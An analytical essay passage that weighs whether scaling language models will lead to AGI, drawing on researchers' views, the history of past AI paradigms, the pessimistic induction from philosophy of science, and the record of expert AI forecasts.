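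Sutskever has said little about the remedy. He expects more use of value functions, running estimates of success like those in temporal-difference learning, but he thinks they only save time. He says he has opinions about the missing principle but that circumstances prevent him from discussing them. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) suggests that SSI probably has no great ideas its competitors lack, and points out that Vicarious and Numenta, two earlier start-ups devoted to basic research, never turned their research into successful products. Outsiders can't check this suspicion about SSI while its ideas remain secret.

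Sutskever also argued that a new idea doesn't need the largest computers, since AlexNet used two graphics chips and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that people adopted the transformer because it kept working as they gave it more computation, and Sutskever agreed. A small laboratory may therefore find the right idea and be unable to show that it is right.

Sutskever clarified after the interview that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). That makes his position more plausible and harder to test. He isn't breaking with deep learning. When Patel mentioned a difficulty with value functions, Sutskever replied that it showed a "lack of faith in deep learning".

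### Core Automation and the search for a new architecture

Jerry Tworek once expected reinforcement learning to lead straight to AGI. In 2026 he founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had worked on Google's Gemini models. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that the company wants learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than transformers.

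Tworek believes that models must be designed to keep learning after release. Without further training, a transformer can take in new information only through its input, which requires more computation as it grows. Further training would change its weights, but according to Stellar Moments, he considers current training too fragile for that because it "explodes" without constant attention. Models in training quite often start producing gibberish, which people rarely do after hearing something new.

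In the interview that 许 summarised, Tworek blamed the transformer's long dominance partly on the difficulty of testing anything else. Researchers had to write difficult code for each new design and then persuade a large organisation to scale it up. Coding agents have made writing the code much faster. If an experiment takes a day instead of a month, a small team can try 30 times as many. This argument is reasonable but odd for a critic, since it depends on language models being good enough to help find their successor. He also called it a losing game for a new company to train transformers in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic. That would give a founder a reason to pursue other designs even if transformers had years of progress left.

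The evidence for Core Automation's methods is thin. The claim that its systems might need a hundredth of the data came from social media posts, according to Rzeczpospolita. Established companies are also working on continual learning. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nested Learning* (2026) is an interview with Ali Behrouz, a Google researcher whose design updates some layers of a network often and others rarely, so it can pick up new information without losing its core knowledge. Jeff Dean praised the design as a possible paradigm shift. If it works, Google could add it to its existing models, and continual learning would arrive as an improvement to language models.

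Core Automation's plans are the most radical of the group. According to AI CERTs, they include reconsidering gradient descent, which adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Nearly all deep learning depends on it. A company that replaced both the transformer and gradient descent could fairly claim to have overturned deep learning, though not the broader approach of learning from data.

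### Program search with a neural guide

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles while at Google, wants to combine neural networks with a search for short programs. In a puzzle with coloured grids, the program might be "find the largest shape, then turn it red". If the computer has 100 basic operations and the answer combines five of them, there are 10 billion possible programs. If a network narrows each step to the five most likely operations, only 3,125 programs remain. The computer can run each one on the worked examples and discard those that give the wrong grid. In January 2025, Chollet and Mike Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to develop this approach.

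Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, gave an early demonstration in June 2024. He had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle, kept those that fitted the examples, and solved 50% of a public set from the first ARC test. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which also uses language models to propose programs and software to score them, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49.

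Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tried the search without any neural network. Their program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. The best large language models do far better, although they aren't restricted to the contest's modest hardware. The experiment is good evidence that search is cheap and can improve a neural network's results, but it doesn't show that language models need search. Case and Danger don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI.

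This approach would revive part of symbolic AI without overturning deep learning, because the network would still make the guesses. Coding agents may already be doing a less tidy version of this.

### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research. Twenty-four experienced researchers worked on it from summer 2024 and also surveyed the wider community (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of respondents thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

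The survey had 475 respondents. AAAI (2025) reports that 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research, and that about 20% were students. The Decoder adds that 53% were in North America. Respondents volunteered, so they may not be typical even of AAAI's members. They could also skip topics, and only 36% answered the questions for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% figure is based on about 170 people's answers.

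The wording is a bigger difficulty, because "current approaches" could mean pre-training alone or include the reinforcement learning behind o1, which was only months old. Someone who answered "unlikely" might have been thinking of larger versions of GPT-4, and could be impressed by everything since without contradicting that answer. The panel's list of weaknesses in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* includes long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events, which are much the same gaps that the new companies want to fill. The survey is decent evidence that academic researchers in early 2025 doubted the strong scaling view. Nobody seems to have asked a similar group the same question since, so it is unknown how many have changed their minds.

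### The money behind the alternatives

Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 research laboratories, or "neolabs", founded within two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. SSI had reportedly raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. AMI Labs announced about $1 billion in funding in March 2026. Core Automation raised $100 million in its first round, according to Sacra, and Axios (2026) found in an August regulatory filing that it was seeking up to $500 million more.

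The $23 billion includes $2 billion raised by Thinking Machines, which sells a service for adapting existing language models, so not all of the money is a bet against them.

These are large sums for companies with few products, but small compared with the money going into language models. Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, about half of what all 29 laboratories raised per year. Anthropic raised $30 billion in one round in February 2026. The alternatives are much better funded than neural networks were in the 1970s, so a good idea has a fair chance of a serious test, though nearly all of them still can't afford one at the scale of the leading language models.

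### How the critics' predictions have turned out

Some of the critics' forecasts are old enough to check. The table includes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for decades that neural networks need symbolic components.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| LeCun, 2016: most learning will come from predicting data, with reward as a small last part | Right about language models for the next eight years or so. The share of reinforcement learning has grown since |
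| LeCun, January 2022: not even a "GPT-5000" could learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong. GPT-4 could answer such questions in March 2023 |
| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Wrong about progress in general. He was right that made-up facts would remain a problem |
| Marcus, March 2024: by the end of the year, several models will match GPT-4, with no GPT-5 or a disappointing one | Right. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. But OpenAI announced o3, a major advance, in December 2024 |
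| Chollet, December 2024: o3 may score under 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2 test | Right. The released version scored about 3%, but another model reached 77% in February 2026 |

Critics did worst when they claimed that a model trained on text could never do some specific task. Chollet did better by giving a number for a particular system on a particular test, but even the weakness he found lasted only about a year. A handful of well-known cases can't give a reliable success rate, especially since people tend to repeat the embarrassing ones.

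Other forecasts are still open. Tworek said in August 2026 that people would play an important part in AI research for only about two more years. Sutskever's doubt about a hundredfold increase has no date. At Davos in January 2025, LeCun said that within three to five years nobody "in their right mind" would use the current kind of language model as the central component of an AI system. He had made a similar five-year forecast in 2023, so his deadline has already moved from 2028 to 2030. The words "central component" may also make the forecast hard to judge, because both sides could claim they were right if a system combines a language model with a world model.

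## What the record allows one to infer about scaling

One argument against scaling is that earlier methods also had confident supporters and did not lead to general intelligence. Since the 1950s, seven methods or families of methods have either led AI research or attracted very large claims.

| Method | What supporters claimed | Years of dominance | What displaced it | Level of the change | Fate |
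|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic search and planning | Machines would soon handle the same range of problems as the human mind | 1956 to about 1980 | Expert systems | Research programme | Overturned as a general theory; absorbed into game programs; still used for planning |
| Perceptrons | Later versions would recognise people and translate speech | Never dominant | Symbolic AI, which had most of the money | General principle | Revived with hidden layers and a new learning rule |
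| Expert systems | Expert performance comes mainly from specific knowledge, which people can write down | About 1980 to 1990 | Statistical learning | General principle | Overturned; rules absorbed into business software |
| Cyc and other large ontologies | With enough hand-written knowledge, a machine could learn the rest by reading | Never dominant | Language models, which learned such knowledge from text | General principle | The original goal failed; ontologies survive in medicine and web search |
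| N-grams, Bayesian networks and support vector machines | Better results on shared tests | 1990s to 2012 | Deep neural networks | Technique | Overturned in vision and language; still useful when data is scarce |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward alone could produce every ability | Never dominant | Pre-training on text | Research programme | Absorbed as a stage in training language models |
| Deep learning, since 2020 mainly large language models | In the strong version, AGI needs no further basic idea | About 2013 to today | Nothing so far | None yet | Open |

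Only three of the seven had most of the field's papers, money and prestige and then lost them: symbolic search, expert systems, and the statistical techniques of the 1990s and 2000s. Supporters of the statistical techniques hardly broke a promise, because they mostly promised better scores. Expert systems are also a doubtful case of a broken promise. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful programs for narrow tasks. Of the 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI he drew on, only three date from between 1971 and 1992, and all three were extrapolations of the growth of computing power.

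Lenat expected much more from hand-written knowledge, but his Cyc project was never the dominant approach. Symbolic search is therefore the one clear case in which the leaders of a dominant method forecast general machine intelligence and the method then lost its dominance.

### The argument from past failures

Philosophers of science have argued for decades over a similar inference. Many of them hold that a theory that explains and predicts a great deal must be at least roughly true, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied with a list of successful theories about things that, as far as anyone can now tell, never existed. One described light as waves in an invisible substance called the aether, and physicists used it to predict a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow, which experiments confirmed. Other philosophers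 have concluded from such cases that, because so many successful theories turned out to be false, today's probably will too. This argument is known as the pessimistic induction.

Laudan also gave examples of unsuccessful theories that were later accepted. Most 18th-century chemists abandoned atomic theory because it explained so little. Continental drift did badly for about thirty years, until a heavily modified version became standard in the 1960s and 1970s. Neural networks have a similar history, and anyone who judged them by their results in 1975 would have made the same mistake as the chemists.

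The main reply to the pessimistic induction is that the important parts of old theories often survive. Physicists gave up the aether, for example, but still use Fresnel's equations for reflected light. Psillos, in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, argues that central terms of past theories can still refer to things that science recognises today, and tries to shorten the list of failures until it no longer supports the induction. *In defense of convergent realism* (1982) goes further, arguing that a theory might be approximately true even if its central terms refer to nothing.

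The philosopher of science Stanford (2003) calls the best-known replies of this kind only "Pyrrhic victories". One difficulty is that people usually learn which parts deserved to survive only after the replacement. A physicist in 1850 who knew that some part of the theory of light would last could easily have guessed that it was the aether, which physicists later abandoned.

AI methods differ from theories because they are tools. When chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, they concluded that it had never existed, whereas giving up STRIPS doesn't imply that it never found a plan. But the claim that a method is enough for general intelligence can be false, and the pessimistic induction has some force against it. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI researchers believed that the principles behind great chess underlay all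 intelligent behaviour. Deep Blue later won at chess but could do nothing else. A 1982 article in *Fortune* had called this kind of reasoning the "first-step fallacy", in which researchers took a simple program's success as a sign that an intelligent machine was on its way. Current language models have succeeded at far more varied tasks, so their success is stronger evidence that their methods are enough for general intelligence, but it does not prove it.

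The reply that parts of an overturned approach survive also applies to AI. In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum believed that AI systems need knowledge and that people should write it down. Only the first belief survived, and they would hardly have expected it to survive without the second. Someone who expects part of today's approach to last similarly cannot be sure which part it will be. It could be the transformer, pre-training on text, or only the practice of adjusting weights to reduce an error.

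Supporters of a current theory sometimes answer Laudan by saying that the failures come from immature sciences. He objected that some of them define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones, which makes the claim true by definition. A supporter of scaling could dismiss everything before 2012 as AI's immature period in the same way. To avoid Laudan's objection, they would need a sign of maturity other than deep learning's survival.

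Explaining the early failures is a better way to discount them. Sun suggests that symbolic methods led for so long because computers could hold only very simplified descriptions of the world, so programs had to make up for the missing information by explicit reasoning. With richer models learned from data, programs have less to make up for. On this account, the early methods were shaped by a shortage of computing power that has since eased, so the early record would be a weaker guide to the present. However, it is easy to fit an explanation to events after they have happened.

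### Five changes or one

If changes of method came at random but at a steady average rate, one could calculate the chance of at least one more within ten years:

chance = 1 − e^(−10 × past changes/69)

Domingos's list in Hao's article has six dominant techniques, and therefore five changes. Over the 69 years from Simon's speech in 1957 to 2026, that is an average of 0.72 changes per decade. At that rate, the chance of a decade without a change is e^−0.72, or about 48%, and the chance of at least one change is about 52%.

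| What counts as a change | Past changes | Chance of another within ten years | Range, given so few cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new ruling technique, on Domingos's list | 5 | 52% | 21% to 82% |
| A new paradigm, on Dhar's list | 3 | 35% | 9% to 72% |
| A new principle: learned knowledge instead of hand-written | 1 | 13% | 0.4% to 55% |

The ranges come from a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate. With only five events, the true rate could easily be half or twice the observed one, and a single event gives almost no information about how often such events occur.

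The counts are also open to dispute. Domingos's list includes techniques that never dominated, such as Bayesian networks, and leaves out others that could equally be included. According to Senator, case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one, dominated the AAAI conference in 1990. Adding it as a sixth change would raise the 52% to 58%. One could also start counting in 1990, once language researchers had begun to learn from data. There has been no change of principle in the 36 years since, so the formula would give an absurd chance of zero.

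Changes of dominant method are harder to count because fields changed at different times. Language research turned to learned knowledge around 1990, but vision researchers went on designing features by hand until 2012, and no learned method seriously competed in planning until about 2025. This could be one slow change or three separate ones.

The most serious problem is the assumption of a steady rate, which nobody has a good reason to make. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposes a test for forecasts that simply extend a historical pattern, which is to ask whether the pattern would still be there if history had gone slightly differently. The paper applies this test to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which uses the timing of past upheavals, such as the arrival of farming and industry, to predict the next one.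 Industry might have arrived much later if Europe had lacked large coal reserves, so the dates in the model look partly accidental.

The changes in AI could also easily have come at different times. Without millions of video game players, graphics chips might not have been cheap in 2012, and AlexNet might have come years later. If Minsky had encouraged Paul Werbos in the early 1970s, neural networks might have returned a decade sooner. The field has also grown enormously. More researchers could find a successor to the dominant method faster, or more slowly if they all work on the same method. Armstrong and colleagues found it much harder to imagine a different past that would have upset Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. It seemed to need little more than a lasting technological civilisation and perhaps a free market.

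The 52% and the 13% are therefore examples rather than forecasts. Two people who accept the same history can disagree this much about the future if one counts techniques and the other counts principles.

### Is deep learning a special case?

Deep learning has led for about 13 years, longer than the decade that Domingos allows each technique. Supporters of scaling can cite this as one of several ways in which it differs from earlier methods. But symbolic search led for more than twenty years, and statistical techniques led language research for about as long. Large language models, the part of deep learning that the scaling view depends on, have led for only about six years.

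Deep learning is useful for far more tasks than expert systems were. MYCIN's rules about bacteria were no help in configuring a computer, whereas one language model can translate, write code and summarise a contract. A rival has to match deep learning at many jobs, or clearly beat it at a few important ones. That makes a quick and complete replacement less likely, but it doesn't prove that the method is sufficient. In the 1830s and 1840s, scientists used aethers and similar invisible fluids to explain light, heat and electricity. Laudan thinks it would be hard to find a more successful family of theories from that time, yet they were later abandoned.

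Senator cites an estimate of more than $252 billion in corporate AI investment in 2024, compared with about $1 billion for expert systems in 1985. After adjusting for inflation, the 2024 figure is more than 80 times as large, though it covers every kind of AI. Large budgets pay for thorough testing of the method and many small improvements. They also give companies a reason to keep repairing what they have. Investors can leave for reasons unrelated to a method's merits, as they left the makers of Lisp machines when ordinary workstations became cheaper.

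The measured trends are the most important difference. Lenat couldn't calculate how much Cyc would improve with ten times as many assertions, while a language model developer can estimate the drop in prediction error before paying for a training run. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes progress through hard work and money, which it calls "grind", from progress through insight. People are often fairly good at predicting grind. Mathematicians seldom guess when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture, because a proof may need an idea nobody has had yet.

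Scaling laws predict grind very well. But the strong scaling view also holds that only grind remains, and Armstrong and Sotala argue that nobody should accept a forecast based on grind until the forecaster has made a good case for that claim. A falling error curve isn't enough to make the case, because it doesn't show whether the lowest reachable error would be enough for AGI, or whether another method's error would fall faster.

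### Concentration on one method

The present does resemble the past in one respect. By the 1980s, AI textbooks no longer discussed neural networks, so students had little chance to learn about the method that would later become dominant. There is some evidence that AI research has become concentrated again, this time on deep learning.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) measured the variety of topics in the field. Variety grew while deep learning was new and researchers were trying it in many settings, then stopped growing and may have started to fall. Companies covered a narrower range of topics than universities and public bodies. They focused on language, vision, information retrieval and the hardware for larger networks, and paid less attention to health, ethics and law. Smaller academic institutions seemed to preserve some of the variety. The paper speculates that companies' collaborations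 steer other researchers towards deep learning.

Those findings predate ChatGPT. Senator reports that researchers have since moved from universities to industry, where research is narrower, for the infrastructure that large models require. Language models appeared in only a small share of the conference paper titles he counted, but many of the other papers probably used deep learning too.

The concentration of people and money on scaling weakens one common argument for it, that no other approach performs nearly as well. Alternatives with few researchers and small budgets will look weak whether or not they are, which is partly why neural networks looked weak in 2005. This is a reason to be less sure that scaling is the best route. But concentration is also a reason to expect scaling to stay in the lead for some time, because a new method needs people and money before it can compete.

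### Replacement without a slowdown

People who say that scaling will fail may mean that another method will replace it or that progress will slow. Each has happened without the other. AlexNet greatly improved computer vision when it displaced hand-designed features, and the transformer did much the same for translation when it displaced recurrent networks. In Britain in the 1970s, funding collapsed and work slowed, although no other method replaced symbolic AI. Expert systems lost their investors and their dominance at about the same time, which may be why people tend to expect replacement and slowdown together.

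Historians disagree about when AI slowed down. Muehlhauser found that some date the first AI winter from about 1973, the year of the Lighthill report. But Nils Nilsson, who helped write STRIPS and later a history of the field, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept total funding up. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered "explosive growth" at MIT's laboratory in 1974 and a gloomier mood a few years later.

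The two forecasts have opposite implications for when AGI arrives. If developers ran short of data or money and nobody had a better method, AGI would come later. If someone invented a method that learned as much from a hundredth of the data, AGI could come sooner, especially if the method ran well on the chips companies had already bought for language models. Jerry Tworek, for example, thinks current methods are incomplete but expects AGI by 2029.

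A list of replaced methods is therefore evidence only about the replacement of methods. The supply of data, the price of computation and investors' willingness to keep paying are better evidence about whether progress will slow.

### How good the experts' forecasts have been

Researchers' own confidence is another possible guide. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. In 34 of the 95, the date was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One explanation they discuss is that such a date makes the work seem important now but can't be proved wrong during the forecaster's current career. They found no support for the popular suspicion that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

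One of Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) main findings, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a spreadsheet error, and both Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that he had coded the data one way and that its meaning was then misunderstood. Grace could find the error because Armstrong and Sotala had made their data public. The total of 34 predictions should still hold because it doesn't depend on who counted as an expert.

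Published predictions are also a poor sample of the field's views, since researchers who have no idea when AGI will arrive seldom publish a date. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The oldest survey he knew of, from 1972, gives a different impression. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence.

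| Expected wait, from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

Most of them were much more cautious than Simon or Minsky, although by then they had seen some of the early disappointments.

Some famous promises are also unreliable as evidence. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied having said it. In 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this forecast, because Simon expected people to keep their advantage in some jobs. This defence is weak because Simon meant a comparative advantage, so people would keep the jobs in which machines beat them by the least. He still predicted that machines would be able to do every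 job, and he was wrong.

The best sceptics of the 1960s doubted particular methods. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised contemporary AI in a report for the RAND Corporation. Muehlhauser considers his criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues agree that Dreyfus was prescient, and note that by every reasonable measure the experts at Dartmouth should have been the more reliable forecasters. But Dreyfus often wrote that a digital computer could never do something when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of 1965. Anyone who took him literally would have drawn the wrong conclusion about computers in general.

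Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more careful. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component has an easily described function. This is a fair description of a trained neural network. Two years later he wrote that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells for ten or twenty years without a real breakthrough in neurophysiology.

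The record should include failed dismissals as well as failed promises. Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers to the perceptron would lead nowhere. Simon and Newell thought brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess. Lenat and Feigenbaum treated the hope for a big enough neural network as wishful thinking, and some critics of language models have recently made similar mistakes. Minsky, Simon and Lenat also made some of the best-known promises. They overrated the approach they were working on and underrated its rivals, which is a reason to give less weight to enthusiasm for scaling from researchers who work on it and to contempt for it from founders of rival approaches.

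Surveys of larger groups have done somewhat better. Levermore (2023) compared experts' 2016 forecasts with later events. Text generation and coding advanced faster than the experts expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. He took the results as slight evidence that the experts could tell which areas would advance fastest, even though they got the dates wrong.

Research on expertise helps explain this uneven record. Armstrong and Sotala explain that experts judge best when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting AGI. However, an engineer who uses small training runs to predict a larger model's error finds out within months whether the prediction was right and can correct the method. The engineer's confidence is good evidence about the next model, but much weaker evidence that a long series of such models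 will end in AGI.
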